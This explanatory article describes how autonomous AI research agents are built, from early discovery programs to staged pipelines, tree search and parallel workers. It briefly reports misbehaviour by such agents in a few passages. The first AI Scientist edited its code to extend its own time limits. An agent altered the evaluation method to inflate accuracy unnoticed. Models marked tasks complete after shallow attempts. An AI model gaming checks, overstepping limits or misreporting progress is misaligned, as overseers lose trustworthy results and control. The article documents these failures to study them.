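# How autonomous AI research agents are built: workflows, feedback loops, teams of agents and human oversight

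## Research agents, research stages and earlier discovery machines

An autonomous research agent is a computer system, built around a language model, that chooses and carries out at least some of the steps of a research project itself. Its work can range from only proposing ideas to taking an idea through to a finished manuscript. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such systems, includes a system if it, rather than a person, selects what to do next within at least one part of the research process. This excludes conversations in which a person drives every step. Much of the evidence about these agents comes from machine learning research, where the experiments are programs and an outsider can inspect the code, the data and the runs.

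### How an agent works

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of writing to produce a plausible continuation of the text it is given. It can describe an experiment but cannot run one on its own, so developers surround it with ordinary software, called a scaffold or harness, which supplies instructions and a list of tools, such as a command line, a file editor or a literature search. To use a tool, the model writes a request in an agreed format, known as a tool call. The scaffold runs the tool and adds the output to the text that the model reads next. The model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, so in a long project the scaffold has to drop or shorten older material, or store it in files that the model can reopen. The model, scaffold and tools together make an agent.

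Suppose a researcher gives an agent a program that trains a neural network to recognise handwritten digits, and asks for higher accuracy on images the network never sees in training. The agent first reads the instruction, the program, and the log of an earlier run that reached 91 percent accuracy. It then chooses an action, such as cutting the learning rate (which sets how far the network adjusts after each batch of examples) to a tenth of its value. The scaffold edits the file and runs the program. Ten minutes later the new log enters the context window, showing that accuracy reached 93 percent and was still rising when training stopped. The agent reads the log and chooses its next action, perhaps a longer run at the new rate. The cycle repeats until the model marks the task complete or the scaffold reaches a limit on time or money.

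The two-point gain may be due to chance, and nothing in this cycle checks for that. Training starts from random numbers, so a second run with the same settings might give 91 percent again. If the agent tries forty settings and reports the best, part of the apparent advantage will be luck, and the agent may base later choices on it. Repeating each run from several random starts would help, as would keeping a further set of images for one final test. These precautions have to come from the instructions, the scaffold or the model's training.

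### The stages of a research project

A full project contains many such cycles. Ding and colleagues list its stages as generating ideas, reviewing literature, designing and running experiments, analysing results, drafting manuscripts and reviewing them. Each stage uses output from the others and produces its own, usually a file, which engineers call an artifact.

| Stage | Takes in | Hands on |
|---|---|---|
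| Forming an idea | A topic or problem, some earlier work | A hypothesis or a proposed method |
| Reviewing the literature | The idea, a collection of papers | Related work, and a view on whether the idea is new |
| Designing experiments | The hypothesis, the available data and equipment | A plan: what to vary, what to measure, what to compare against |
| Running experiments | The plan | Programs, logs and raw measurements |
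| Analysing results | Logs and measurements | Tables, figures and a conclusion about the hypothesis |
| Writing up | The conclusion and everything behind it | A manuscript |
| Reviewing | The manuscript, ideally with code and logs | Objections, a score or a decision |

Real projects rarely keep to this order. Reading often comes before the idea, and researchers may have to return to the experiments after a reviewer objects. Some systems cover only one row of the table, while others, such as The AI Scientist (2024), go from an idea to a manuscript and a simulated review.

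Errors can also go unnoticed at every handover. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, gives several examples: a simulation may implement the wrong model, a robot may receive the right command and fail physically, and a statistical analysis may be mathematically correct but answer the wrong question. Errors of this last kind are hard to notice because every later stage can still go well. If the plan compares a new method with a weak rival, the programs will run and the figures will match the logs, but the manuscript will still mislead readers about how good the method is.

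### Pipelines and closed loops

A pipeline runs the research stages once, in order. In a closed loop, the results of one experiment determine what the system tries next. *A review of active learning approaches to experimental design for uncovering biological networks* (Sverchkov and Craven, 2017) describes the same contrast in machine learning. The standard approach is to build a model from data and then use it. Active learning adds a component that uses the current model to select the most informative new data, then updates the model with that data.

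One of the methods they review, by Ideker and colleagues, shows how a program can make that selection. The task is to work out which genes in a cell switch which others on or off. At any moment the program holds a set of M candidate networks that all fit the data so far. For each possible experiment it computes what every candidate predicts, counts the number l<sub>x</sub> of candidates that predict each outcome x, and calculates

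H = −Σ<sub>x</sub> (l<sub>x</sub>/M) log₂(l<sub>x</sub>/M).

If there are eight candidates and all of them predict the same outcome for an experiment, that experiment scores 0 because its result could not separate them. An even split between two outcomes scores 1, and eight different predictions score 3, the maximum. The program picks the experiment with the highest score, discards the candidates that the result contradicts, and recalculates the scores. The second experiment can't be chosen in advance because it depends on the first result.

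The digit example is also a closed loop, but it feeds back only a score. Engineers can build such a mechanical loop for almost anything with a metric, but a validated loop needs an outside test that can show the hypothesis is wrong.

### Discovery programs before language models

Attempts to automate discovery go back to the 1960s, when a Stanford group built DENDRAL, a program that inferred the structure of molecules from mass spectra (measurements of the masses of a molecule's fragments). Its successor, Meta-DENDRAL, used examples to learn rules for interpreting such spectra. In the 1970s the computer scientist Douglas Lenat built AM, a program for discovery in mathematics. *Automated Theory Formation in Mathematics* (Lenat, 1977) describes how AM started with about a hundred incomplete concepts from elementary set theory and 250 heuristics, or rules of thumb, for deciding what to explore.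 Within an hour it had rediscovered hundreds of familiar concepts, including the natural numbers, and theorems such as the unique factorisation of numbers into primes.

It was hard to establish how much of this came from the program. Ritchie and Hanna (1984) complained that AM's techniques were "somewhat obscure" despite its impressive performance. Lenat later traced much of its success to the programming language Lisp, which is so closely related to mathematics that small changes to a piece of code often yielded another meaningful concept. Similar changes to heuristics almost always produced useless rules.

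The BACON programs, which Pat Langley, Herbert Simon and colleagues developed from the late 1970s, looked for numerical laws. Miller and Banerjee (2025), in *The BACON system for equation discovery from scientific data*, rebuilt the program and explain the rule at its core. If one quantity rises while another falls, multiply them; if both rise or fall together, divide one by the other; stop on reaching a quantity that stays constant. Here is the route to Kepler's third law, which relates a planet's distance from the sun (D) to the time it takes to complete an orbit (P):

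| Planet | D | P | D/P | D²/P | D³/P² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 4 | 8 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 9 | 27 | 0.333 | 3 | 1 |

D and P rise together, so the program divides D by P. D/P falls as D rises, so it multiplies the two and gets D²/P. D²/P rises as D/P falls, so it multiplies these and gets D³/P², which is constant. Langley's *Rediscovering Physics with BACON.3* reports that a later version also rediscovered forms of the ideal gas law, Coulomb's law and Ohm's law.

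The three planets are invented. Heeffer, in *Models of Scientific Discovery*, notes that BACON's developers admitted having "contrived" the figures to fit the law exactly, although a later version worked from more realistic ones. For the law of refraction, which relates the angles of a light ray as it enters water or glass, the developers gave the program the sines of the angles, and choosing the sine is most of the discovery. Heeffer also checked the refraction tables of the ancient astronomer Ptolemy, which were the main authority for centuries. They fit a simple quadratic formula perfectly, so a program that worked from them could have found the wrong law. Heeffer criticizes BACON as an account of how scientists made these discoveries, but he accepts that it could find laws in the data it received. Its autonomy was limited because people had already done a large share of the work by picking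 out the right quantities.

Lenat's next program, EURISKO, ran a closed loop. *EURISKO* (1983) describes the loop's three steps as select, execute and post-mortem, meaning that the program picked a task, worked on it and then analysed what happened. In its best-known application, it designed fleets for a tournament of a space-war game with over a hundred pages of rules. EURISKO simulated battles between fleets, looked for what distinguished the winner, turned the difference into a design rule and used that rule to shape the next fleet. It started with a fleet of twenty large ships and ended with 96 ships, most of them carrying many small missiles, and this fleet won the tournament. The search took 1,300 hours of computing. But Lenat had first entered 146 concepts about the game by hand, and about every twelve hours of machine time he went through the results, removing rules he considered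 invalid and rewarding those he liked. He gave himself 60 percent of the credit and the program 40 percent, adding that neither could have won alone.

### Adam, the robot scientist

EURISKO could test its designs in simulation because the game consisted entirely of rules. Natural science needs measurements, which most of the early programs could not make. Sparkes, Aubrey and colleagues (2010) wrote in *Towards Robot Scientists for autonomous scientific discovery* that most discovery programs, unlike their own machine Adam, still neither fed results back into their models nor designed or ran their own experiments.

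Adam studied chemical reactions in baker's yeast whose enzymes (the proteins that drive the reactions) biologists could not match to any gene. It had a logical model of yeast metabolism and a database of genes from many organisms. For each reaction, Adam looked up genes that code for the same class of enzyme in other species and searched the yeast genome for similar sequences. Each match gave a hypothesis that a particular yeast gene codes for the enzyme. Adam then used the model to choose a nutrient close to the reaction in the metabolic network and predict that yeast without the gene should respond differently to it from normal yeast. Robotic equipment grew both strains with and without the nutrient, and the *Supporting Online Material* to the team's 2009 paper gives 24 repeats for each combination. Plate readers tracked growth by how cloudy each well became, and statistical software tested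 whether the two strains differed in their response. The result could then be used to update the model. By design, people only had to supply yeast strains and consumables.

Adam formed and tested 20 hypotheses about 13 enzymes, and its experiments confirmed 12 of the hypotheses with high confidence. The team checked three conclusions by hand in the laboratory. A literature search found existing evidence for another six hypotheses, so these served as a check on the method rather than as discoveries. Ross King, who led the project, and his colleagues published the results in *The Automation of Science* in 2009. The University of Cambridge (2009) announced "simple but new scientific knowledge", which seems fair. In a separate demonstration, Adam ran repeated automatic cycles on a problem from an earlier robot project whose answer biologists already knew.

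One of the 20 hypotheses was probably wrong. Adam predicted that a gene called YIL033C codes for the enzyme glutaminase. It tested 11 nutrients that should affect a strain without that enzyme, and all 11 did. However, good evidence suggests that the gene codes for part of a protein that regulates other enzymes, which may be enough to explain the same growth pattern. Adam's model contained no regulation of this kind, so it could not consider this explanation. The physical test was sound, and a person found the problem by reading the literature.

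### What "autonomous" can mean

All of Adam's hypotheses had the same form, so one kind of growth experiment could test them all. An agent built on a language model can take up almost any question a person can put into words, but many of those questions have no ready-made test. Ding and colleagues find that earlier systems usually coupled the search to a means of checking, while the techniques behind newer agents, such as self-criticism and memory, improve exploration but don't guarantee that claims are checked independently. Mathematics is one exception, because software can verify a formal proof line by line. The digit-recognition agent is more typical. Its accuracy figure is evidence of whether a lower learning rate helped, but no part of the cycle tests any explanation the agent writes of why it helped.

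The word "autonomous" can refer to choosing the problem, carrying out the steps, or judging the result, and a system may do one of these without the others. Adam's team chose the problem, built the model and corrected it by hand where they noticed conflicts with the database. Adam then carried out nearly all the steps. To judge the results, software determined whether the growth curves differed, and biologists decided whether the difference established what a gene does. With EURISKO, Lenat chose the game and took part in both the search and the judging.

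Some disputes about the word come from confusing these meanings. Critics told Adam's builders that "laboratory assistant" would be a better name than "scientist", since the machine was not an independent worker. Sparkes and colleagues agreed that it was not, but replied that laboratory assistants do not generally form hypotheses or decide how to test them. Both sides were right, since people set the problem and Adam carried out the work. King, who grades autonomy by how much people intervene, finds that most newer agents based on language models still depend on people to define their objectives and curate their data.

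To assess builders' claims that a system is autonomous, readers need to know who chose the problem, who carried out each step, and who or what judged the result. They also need to know whether the published record is good enough for an outsider to answer these questions.

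## Staged workflows from a topic to a manuscript

The AI Scientist, a system from the Tokyo company Sakana AI, takes a topic in machine learning and works through four phases in a fixed order: ideas, experiments, write-up and review. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes two versions. In the template-based version, the system does its research by modifying a working program that a person supplies, while in the template-free version it writes its own. In both, each phase produces files that the next phase uses.

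| Phase | Starts from | Leaves behind |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas | A topic, plus the code template if there is one | A record for each idea: title, hypothesis and experimental plan |
| Experiments | One idea record | Code, stored measurements, plots and a journal of notes |
| Write-up | The journal, the plots and a blank conference template | A manuscript in LaTeX (a typesetting language) and a PDF |
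| Review | The PDF | Scores, strengths, weaknesses and an accept-or-reject decision |

### Ideas and the novelty filter

In the first phase, the system builds an archive of ideas. In the template-based version, a language model starts from the template and the ideas already in the archive, and proposes a batch of variations and extensions. The system adds these to the archive before the model proposes the next batch. The model also grades each idea from 1 to 10 for interest, novelty and feasibility.

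The system then searches the literature to check each idea's novelty without relying on the model's own opinion. It sends queries to Semantic Scholar, a search engine for academic papers, over up to ten rounds, and can refine each query based on earlier results. It discards an idea that closely resembles a paper it finds. A close match is good evidence that an idea is old. The search is less reliable for showing that an idea is new, because the queries may miss papers from a field that has another name for the same method. *The Agentic Scientist* (Lange, Grillotti and colleagues, 2026), which introduces the system's successor, reports that an independent evaluation by Beel and colleagues (2025) found the novelty checks weak.

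In the template-free version, each idea starts as a short proposal, like a paper's abstract, with a problem, a method and an expected outcome. The system searches the literature while forming ideas, so the results can shape an idea as well as rule it out.

### Experiments and the journal

A typical template trains a small neural network on the works of Shakespeare. The system writes a plan of up to five experiments and runs them in order, using Aider, an open-source coding assistant, to edit the program for each one. If a run crashes, Aider receives the code and the error message and attempts a repair, up to four times per experiment. Each run has a limit of two hours. (Lange and colleagues recall that the first version of the system edited its code to extend its own time limits.)

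After each experiment, the system adds the measurements, plots and observations to a journal. It uses the journal to guide the remaining experiments and to write the results section of the manuscript, so a mistaken note can pass straight into the paper.

The repair step responds only to error messages, so it misses programs that run but implement a different method from the one in the plan. Lu and colleagues list incorrect implementations of the main idea among the system's common failures.

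A template guarantees a working starting point, but it also limits the research to what the system can reach by editing one program. Without a template, the system has to get a program working first, and it divides the experiments into four stages:

1. A preliminary investigation, which ends when a basic prototype runs.
2. Tuning of the settings, which ends when training has become stable and the program has run on at least two datasets.
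3. The main experiments.
4. Ablation studies, which remove or change one component at a time to see how much each contributes.

The last two stages end when the computing budget runs out, even if the hypothesis is still unresolved. Within each stage, the system searches a tree of program variants, and a model picks the most promising one as the starting point for the next stage. Some runs only repeat an earlier experiment from different random starts so that the manuscript can report an average and a spread, a precaution the digit-recognition agent lacked.

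### Writing up

In the template-based version, Aider fills in the blank conference paper section by section. For the related work, the system runs up to 20 rounds of literature search, comparing what it finds with the draft. It writes a justification for each reference it considers adding and uses it to decide how to cite the work. After several editing passes, it compiles the document, with up to five rounds of corrections. In the template-free version, a reasoning model writes the LaTeX directly, and a model that can read images checks whether the figures match their captions. An automated reviewer then judges the PDF.

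The citation search comes too late to improve the research. If it finds a stronger rival method, the manuscript can cite it, but the experiments that should have included that method are over. The 20 rounds of searching also don't guarantee good references, since Lu and colleagues report inaccurate citations as another common failure.

### From a research brief to a task specification

Sakana AI's successor system, The Agentic Scientist (October 2026), does much more work before the first experiment. Lange and colleagues say that the earlier versions checked only loosely whether a program implemented its idea, which could lead to weak experiments and overfitting (gains that hold only on the data used to find them). The new system begins with an executable task specification. A researcher can write this specification or have agents draft it from a research brief in ordinary prose.

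For the digit-recognition problem, the specification might look like this:

- The initial program is the existing training program, which serves as the baseline.
- The search evaluator runs each candidate program, checks that it is valid and returns its accuracy on one set of images. The system uses this score to rank candidates.
- The final evaluator, which is optional, tests the selected program on other images after the search is over.
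- The contract, a file that software can read, defines the form a candidate program must take and how the evaluation works.

To produce a draft, a design agent first turns the brief into an experimental design specifying the method, the computing budget and the two evaluations. A separate agent reviews the design and fixes any problems before another agent writes the code. The scaffold then checks the contract and gives the evaluators a short trial run. Finally, a judge model checks whether the code matches the scientific aim and whether the two evaluators are independent and have no examples in common. The system repairs any draft that fails, and a draft goes forward only once it passes every check.

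Disjoint data matter because the winning program's search score is partly due to luck, as with the forty settings in the digit example. The final evaluator wasn't used to choose the program, so its result doesn't have this bias.

Two of the system's campaigns show why both scores matter. In one, the system improved a program that trains a language model to solve mathematics problems. Accuracy on the search data rose from about 53 percent to about 72 percent in the best run. The gain carried over to test problems not used in the search, where the best program reached 68 percent, compared with 48 percent for the initial program. In the other campaign, the system worked on an optimizer, the part of a training program that determines how to adjust a network. This optimizer was itself a trained network. The search used one collection of images and the final test used another. Ablations could identify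 what had produced the gains during development, but performance on the final images stayed near chance.

Lange and colleagues report that drafting works for simple tasks, such as packing circles into a space, but can fail on larger ones. They prepared the five tasks in their main evaluation by hand. Unlike its predecessors, the new system has no explicit literature search while it forms ideas, only while it writes the manuscript, although its agents often consult the web on their own.

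### Evidence as a phase of its own

Once the specification is ready, the system goes through investigation, evidence and writing phases. During the investigation, parallel workers run repeated cycles. In each cycle, one agent reads the earlier results and writes a plan, a rubric and a hypothesis that an experiment could refute, but it may not run anything. A second agent then writes and tests the programs. Because the hypothesis is written down before the test, the second agent doesn't have to reconstruct it from a conversation. At the end of the phase, the system selects the best correct program that any worker found.

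In the next phase, the system investigates why that program works. An agent compares the selected program's code with the initial program's and proposes baselines (simpler methods to compare against) and ablations, each of which must isolate one innovation. Another agent rejects proposals that are irrelevant or infeasible, or that change more than one thing. The system runs the remaining variants alongside the selected and initial programs, using several random starts if necessary. It then analyzes the selected program further, and software rejects any proposed analysis that would retrain or alter the program.

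This partly addresses a limitation of the digit-recognition agent, which could measure an improvement but not test its explanation. In one campaign, the system worked on a method that converts a document into small changes to a language model's weights, so that the model can answer questions without the document in its input. The test hid up to four numbers in a long text, and the model had to report a specified one. Redesigning the network or adding training objectives left accuracy at 52 percent or lower, but letting the question determine which part of the document to use raised it to 91 percent. The comparisons support the generated paper's conclusion that the difficulty lay in selecting the right part, at least for this artificial test.

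Ablations can also show that some of the system's own choices were poor. In a campaign on predicting frames of the video game Pong, the selected program did better without one of its components. A search that keeps whatever raises the score can easily keep a harmful component that was added together with helpful changes.

Ablations explain why scores differ, but they can't show whether the score was the right thing to measure. That depends on the task specification.

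### FARS and research at volume

Agent Laboratory (2025) also connects literature analysis, experiments and report writing, and lets people give feedback along the way. Its subtitle presents the agents as research assistants. *Agent Systems for Academic Research Automation* (Beneventano, Neumarker and colleagues, 2026) argues that, whatever the agents' job titles, dividing the work helps when the split falls at a real bottleneck and preserves what later stages need.

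FARS (Fully Automated Research System) used a staged design to produce papers in bulk. Its public run began on 12 February 2026, according to *AI Scientist Mission Control (AIMC)* (2026), which analyses its output. *FARS* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that the run lasted 417 hours and produced 166 papers on machine learning, or one every two and a half hours. Computing and model use cost about $186,000, or about $1,120 a paper, compared with the roughly $15 a paper that *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives for The AI Scientist.

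FARS has four main agents, for ideation, planning, experiments and writing, which exchange files through a shared workspace. Ideation alone involves four specialised agents: one leads the work and writes proposals, one summarises papers, one criticises weak directions early, and one accepts proposals or returns them for revision. People supplied nine starting topics, but 94 of the 166 papers fell outside them.

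The planning agent turns each proposal into a list of experiments with ordered steps. According to Tang and colleagues, models tend to attempt everything in one pass on long tasks, and they often mark a task complete after a shallow attempt. The scaffold therefore gives the experiment agent one item at a time. The items follow a set order: preparing the software, running baselines, testing the proposed method, judging whether the evidence supports it, and only then analysing it further. If the evidence doesn't support the hypothesis, the project can still become a paper with a negative result.

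The FARS team recruited volunteers, who wrote 282 reviews covering 140 of the papers. On a scale from 0 to 10, where 6 means acceptance, the average rating was 3.2 and no reviewer gave more than a 6. Of the 95 papers with at least two reviews, only two averaged 6. Presentation scored higher than soundness or contribution, and 93 percent of the reviews criticised the experiments, often for covering too few datasets or settings. The reviewers could also inspect the code and logs, and they flagged integrity problems, such as results they could not verify, in 39 papers.

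Tang and colleagues attribute part of the criticism to the papers' short format, but add that some papers lacked enough evidence even for their one central claim. The design of the checks may also contribute. Software checks that a plan has the right format and order, and a review agent checks that the implementation follows the proposal. If the proposal specifies one dataset but the claim needs five, an experiment on one dataset passes both checks.

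### What stages help with

Dividing research into stages gives each agent a smaller problem. For example, an agent running the third experiment needs the plan, the code and a summary of the first two results. It doesn't need the hundreds of papers the ideation agents searched, which would take up space in its context window.

Files saved between stages also let an outsider see where something went wrong. If a manuscript reports 93 percent accuracy and the log shows 91, the error arose during the write-up. If both show 93 percent but the program was tested on its training images, the error is in the experiment. Tang and colleagues add that an agent that both does the work and reports on it can depart from the plan in ways that are hard to detect afterwards. FARS therefore keeps the list of tasks outside the agent and uses software to check that the outputs are complete. It also saves each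 finished task so that a crash doesn't destroy earlier work.

These advantages depend on what the files contain. Suppose an experiment agent tries forty learning rates and passes on only the best accuracy and the code that produced it. The writing agent can report both accurately and still mislead readers, because its files contain no record of the other thirty-nine attempts.

### How stages fail

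An early error becomes part of the instructions for every later stage. In the mathematics campaign, the task description asked the system to improve the training algorithm but did not say that the evaluation method had to stay the same. In two of three runs with one of the coding agents that Lange and colleagues compared, the system changed the evaluation method, for example by letting the trained model answer a question several times and counting the majority answer. Accuracy rose although training had not improved. Neither the evaluator nor the rubrics caught this, because both were based on a specification that omitted the rule. The researchers found the problem when they checked the programs by hand.

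A second problem is that the stages run in a fixed order, so evidence against a premise often appears after the stage that could have changed it. Suppose a proposal assumes that a dataset contains no duplicates, and the experiment agent finds thousands. A person would go back and rethink the question, but in a strict pipeline the ideation stage is over, so the agent can only work around the duplicates, ignore them or report a failure.

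Retries within a stage don't solve this problem, because they start from the same premise. They may even hide the problem. In FARS, if a proposal repeatedly fails its automated review, the system stops revising it and sends the best draft forward. This prevents an endless loop, but the planning agent may receive a proposal that never met the standard. The Agentic Scientist is more flexible because its workers revise their hypotheses in response to results, but they work within an existing task specification.

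### How errors compound

Even quite reliable stages can make an unreliable workflow. Suppose a project has five stages, each of which succeeds 90 percent of the time. (The figure is invented for illustration.) The chance that all five succeed is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.59,

so about four projects in ten contain at least one error. Now add a check after each stage that catches and repairs half the errors. The error rate per stage falls from 10 percent to 5 percent, and the chance of a clean project rises to 0.95⁵, or 77 percent. More generally, if each of n stages has an error rate e and the checks repair a fraction c of the errors, the chance that none remains is

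(1 − e(1 − c))ⁿ.

To bring the five-stage project up to 90 percent, the checks would have to repair about 79 percent of all errors.

The calculation assumes that success at one stage doesn't affect the chance of success at the next. Real projects probably violate this assumption, because some are harder than others. Suppose half of all projects are easy, with a 99 percent success rate at every stage, and half are hard, with 81 percent. The average at each stage is still 90 percent, but 95 percent of the easy projects and only 35 percent of the hard ones succeed at all five stages, or 65 percent overall. That is higher than the 59 percent calculated under independence, but far too high an estimate for a hard project. With the same 90 percent average at each stage, the share of projects without errors could range from 50 percent, if no project had more than one error, to 90 percent, if the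 errors always fell in the same projects.

The success criteria for each stage also matter, since a check on the writing alone will pass an accurate report of a flawed experiment. Beneventano and colleagues describe this as a mismatch between mostly local checks and the global validity of a manuscript.

The 77 percent figure also assumes that the checks catch every kind of error equally well. A model that reviews its own work, or the work of a copy of itself, may catch slips such as a mislabelled column but share the misunderstanding that led to a bad design. Adding more checks of the same kind would then achieve little. Two independent checks that each catch half the errors would leave a quarter of them, raising the chance of a clean project to 88 percent, but if the second check misses exactly what the first missed, the chance stays at 77 percent. Lange and colleagues acknowledge this circularity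 in their own system, where the same models can both investigate and review. They suggest drawing reviewers from several model families and reproducing the experiments independently.

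## Searching over experiments: keep-if-better loops, tree search and parallel workers

An agent running experiments has to decide which change to try next and which results to build on. The simplest rule is to make one change, measure the result and keep the change if the score improves. *autoresearch* (Karpathy, 2026) popularized this rule for training language models. Other systems search more widely by keeping several candidate programs at once.

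### Keep-if-better loops

Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding employees, built autoresearch around three files. The agent may not edit the first, which prepares the data and measures the result. It may change anything in the second, which trains a small language model. The third contains instructions that a person writes and revises in ordinary prose.

Each experiment trains the model for five minutes, so about a hundred fit into a night. The score is the validation loss in bits per byte, the average number of bits the model needs to encode each byte of text it didn't see in training. A lower score means better predictions. Because the time is fixed, a larger, slower network is an improvement only if it reaches a lower loss within the same five minutes. But the time limit also makes results depend on the hardware, so a change that helps on a fast chip may not help on a slow one.

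Let p<sub>t</sub> be the program the agent has kept after t experiments, q an edited version of it, and L the loss a program reached in its run. The acceptance rule is

p<sub>t+1</sub> = q if L(q) < L(p<sub>t</sub>), and p<sub>t+1</sub> = p<sub>t</sub> otherwise.

Here are three iterations with invented numbers:

| Experiment | Change | Best loss so far | New loss | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
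| 1 | Halve the batch size | 0.9900 | 0.9860 | Keep |
| 2 | Add a layer | 0.9860 | 0.9875 | Discard |
| 3 | Raise the learning rate by a tenth | 0.9860 | 0.9855 | Keep |

The program with the extra layer beat the original, but the agent discarded it because it did worse than the current best. The third change improved the loss by only 0.0005. If two runs of the same program typically differ by 0.001, this gain may be luck, but the agent still keeps the change under the keep-if-better rule, and every later experiment builds on it.

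Computer scientists call this kind of search hill climbing, because it keeps only changes that improve the score. It can get stuck when two changes help together but hurt separately. Suppose a larger network needs a lower learning rate. An agent that tries the larger network alone will discard it, and it will also discard the lower rate if that slows the small network's training. The agent can make both changes in one edit, but it has to propose the combination itself.

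*'The Karpathy Loop'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Karpathy's agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements. Applying them together to a larger model cut its training time by 11 percent. *Auto-research* (adlrocha) reports that some gains from one session did not replicate in the next, and that Karpathy commented that "these things are fragile."

Agents can also get worse at choosing experiments as the loop goes on. *Rehearse* (2026) found that late in the loop, agents judged less accurately, before a run, which proposed change was worth trying. When the agent compared several candidates with records of similar past attempts, the final results were better for the same number of training runs. The evidence comes from 4,000 runs across three loops.

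### Tree search in The AI Scientist

A keep-if-better loop follows a single path and normally doesn't return to a program it has discarded. The template-free version of The AI Scientist keeps its attempts in a tree, in which each node is one experiment. According to Lu and colleagues, a node holds:

- the plan and the program that carries it out
- the measurements, the running time and any error message
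- the figures and the program that drew them
- one model's critique of the code and another's comments on the figures
- a label, either "buggy" or "non-buggy".

A node counts as buggy if its program crashes or if the model that inspects the figures finds a fault, such as a missing legend. In each round, the system picks several nodes, creates a child for each and runs the children in parallel. With a preset probability, it picks a buggy node, and the child is an attempt to repair it. Otherwise, a language model picks the working node it judges most promising from the measurements, the course of training and the plots, and the child is an attempt to improve on that node.

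In the digit-recognition example, suppose the root of the tree reaches 91 percent accuracy. One child lowers the learning rate and reaches 93 percent, while another adds distorted copies of the training images and crashes. A keep-if-better loop would discard the crashed program and continue from the one that reached 93 percent. A tree search can improve the first child and repair the second at the same time. If the repaired program reaches only 92 percent, it stays in the tree, and one of its children may later become the most accurate program.

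Each of the system's four experimental stages has its own tree, and the program selected at the end of one stage becomes the root of the next stage's tree. For example, the ablations start from the best program from the main experiments.

Lu and colleagues give a second account of when the tuning stage ends. In this account, the program has to beat the baseline on metrics that a language model chose right after forming the idea, so the system partly sets its own standard of success.

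Lu and colleagues also varied the number of nodes, using two image collections, and found that papers from larger searches received better scores from their automated reviewer. More nodes give the system more chances to fix bugs and find a method that works, but also more chances to find a lucky result. The reviewer reads only the manuscript, so its scores can't distinguish between these explanations.

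### Parallel workers

The Agentic Scientist runs several workers in parallel, each improving its own best program. A worker takes the next research cycle from a shared queue, tests a hypothesis and replaces its best program only if the new one is correct and scores higher. Workers share conclusions between cycles but keep separate programs. Lange and colleagues compare this to beam search, a method that carries several leading candidates forward instead of one.

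Separate programs let workers explore different directions. If one worker gets stuck after enlarging the network, another may still be improving a version with a different training objective. A single keep-if-better loop would have had to choose between the two early on.

Lange and colleagues compared one, two and four workers in the mathematics campaign, with three runs of each. Two workers matched a single worker's best score in less than half the time, but four brought no further improvement. The researchers suggest that larger groups may converge on similar small improvements. Three runs are too few to establish an ideal number of workers.

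Running experiments in parallel also makes the results harder to interpret. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) describes a loop that runs only one experiment at a time. Its developers accepted slower progress so that the agent could tell which change caused which result. The Agentic Scientist instead addresses this problem by running ablations on the winning program after the search.

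### Evolutionary program search

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, keeps a population of programs and their scores in a database. At each step, the system draws a parent program and several others as examples, and a language model writes a modified version of the parent. An evaluator runs the new program, and the result goes into the database for later rounds. High-scoring programs are more likely to become parents, but the database also preserves variety.

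Variety matters because a weak program may contain a useful part. Suppose the task is to fit as many circles as possible into a square. One program fills the corners well and another the centre, but neither has the best score. A model that reads both may write a third program that combines their strengths. A keep-if-better loop would have discarded both as soon as another program scored higher.

Lange and colleagues place AlphaEvolve in a line of systems that began with FunSearch, which used the same general approach to make mathematical discoveries. AlphaEvolve extended the approach to algorithms and computing infrastructure. All of these systems search for programs that do well on an objective fixed in advance, so their discoveries depend on an evaluator that measures the right thing.

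### Is this just hyperparameter tuning?

A hyperparameter is a setting that someone normally fixes before training, such as the learning rate or the number of layers. Automated methods for choosing hyperparameters are part of a field called AutoML (automated machine learning) and are much older than language-model agents. Kahn reports that some critics thought Karpathy had rediscovered part of AutoML. Karpathy replied that older methods for designing networks were far weaker than his agent, which could write arbitrary code, learn from earlier experiments and use the internet.

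*Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues, 2026) tests the critics' point on autoresearch itself. The researchers extracted 14 settings from Karpathy's training program and compared nine search methods. Each method had 24 hours of training time on one chip, and the researchers ran each three times from different random seeds (the numbers that start a computer's random choices).

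One of the classical methods, TPE, models which settings are common among good runs and which among bad ones, then proposes settings more typical of the good runs. Another, CMA-ES, samples settings from a normal distribution, then shifts and reshapes the distribution towards those that worked. The researchers also built a hybrid called Centaur, in which CMA-ES runs the search, but on 30 percent of trials a language model receives its current state and can override its proposal.

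All methods started from a loss of about 0.991. These are some of the results:

| Method | What it could change | Mean best loss | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centaur with Claude Opus 4.6 | 14 settings | 0.9739 | 0.0012 |
| TPE | 14 settings | 0.9768 | 0.0019 |
| Agent with Claude Opus 4.6 | Any training code | 0.9770 | 0.0027 |
| CMA-ES | 14 settings | 0.9785 | 0.0036 |
| Agent with Qwen3.5-27B | Any training code | 0.9814 | 0.0046 |
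| Random search | 14 settings | 0.9873 | 0.0021 |
| Agent with Qwen3.5-27B | 14 settings | 0.9904 | 0.0002 |

An agent restricted to the 14 settings did worse than random search. It settled early on a narrow region and then made very small changes. Some other methods based on language models wasted around half their trials on settings that exceeded the chip's memory, even though they had access to the history of failures. TPE and CMA-ES learned to avoid such settings.

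Freedom to edit the code helped considerably, but on the task that made autoresearch famous, an agent that could rewrite the whole program still did no better than TPE, an older algorithm that adjusted 14 numbers. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that the best code-editing agent fell short of TPE, but the gap of 0.0002 is about a tenth of its standard error, so with three runs each the two effectively tied.

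Centaur's result suggests that the two approaches have different strengths. In one trial, the language model replaced CMA-ES's proposed attention pattern with one that needs less memory, and rounded the batch sizes to values that suit the hardware. CMA-ES has no such background knowledge, but it keeps better track of what the trials have shown. When the 27-billion-parameter Qwen model controlled 80 percent of the trials, Centaur's loss rose to 0.9902.

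The study tested agents using models from early 2026 on one small task, without access to papers or the web. It shows that agents can amount to expensive tuners, but not that they always do.

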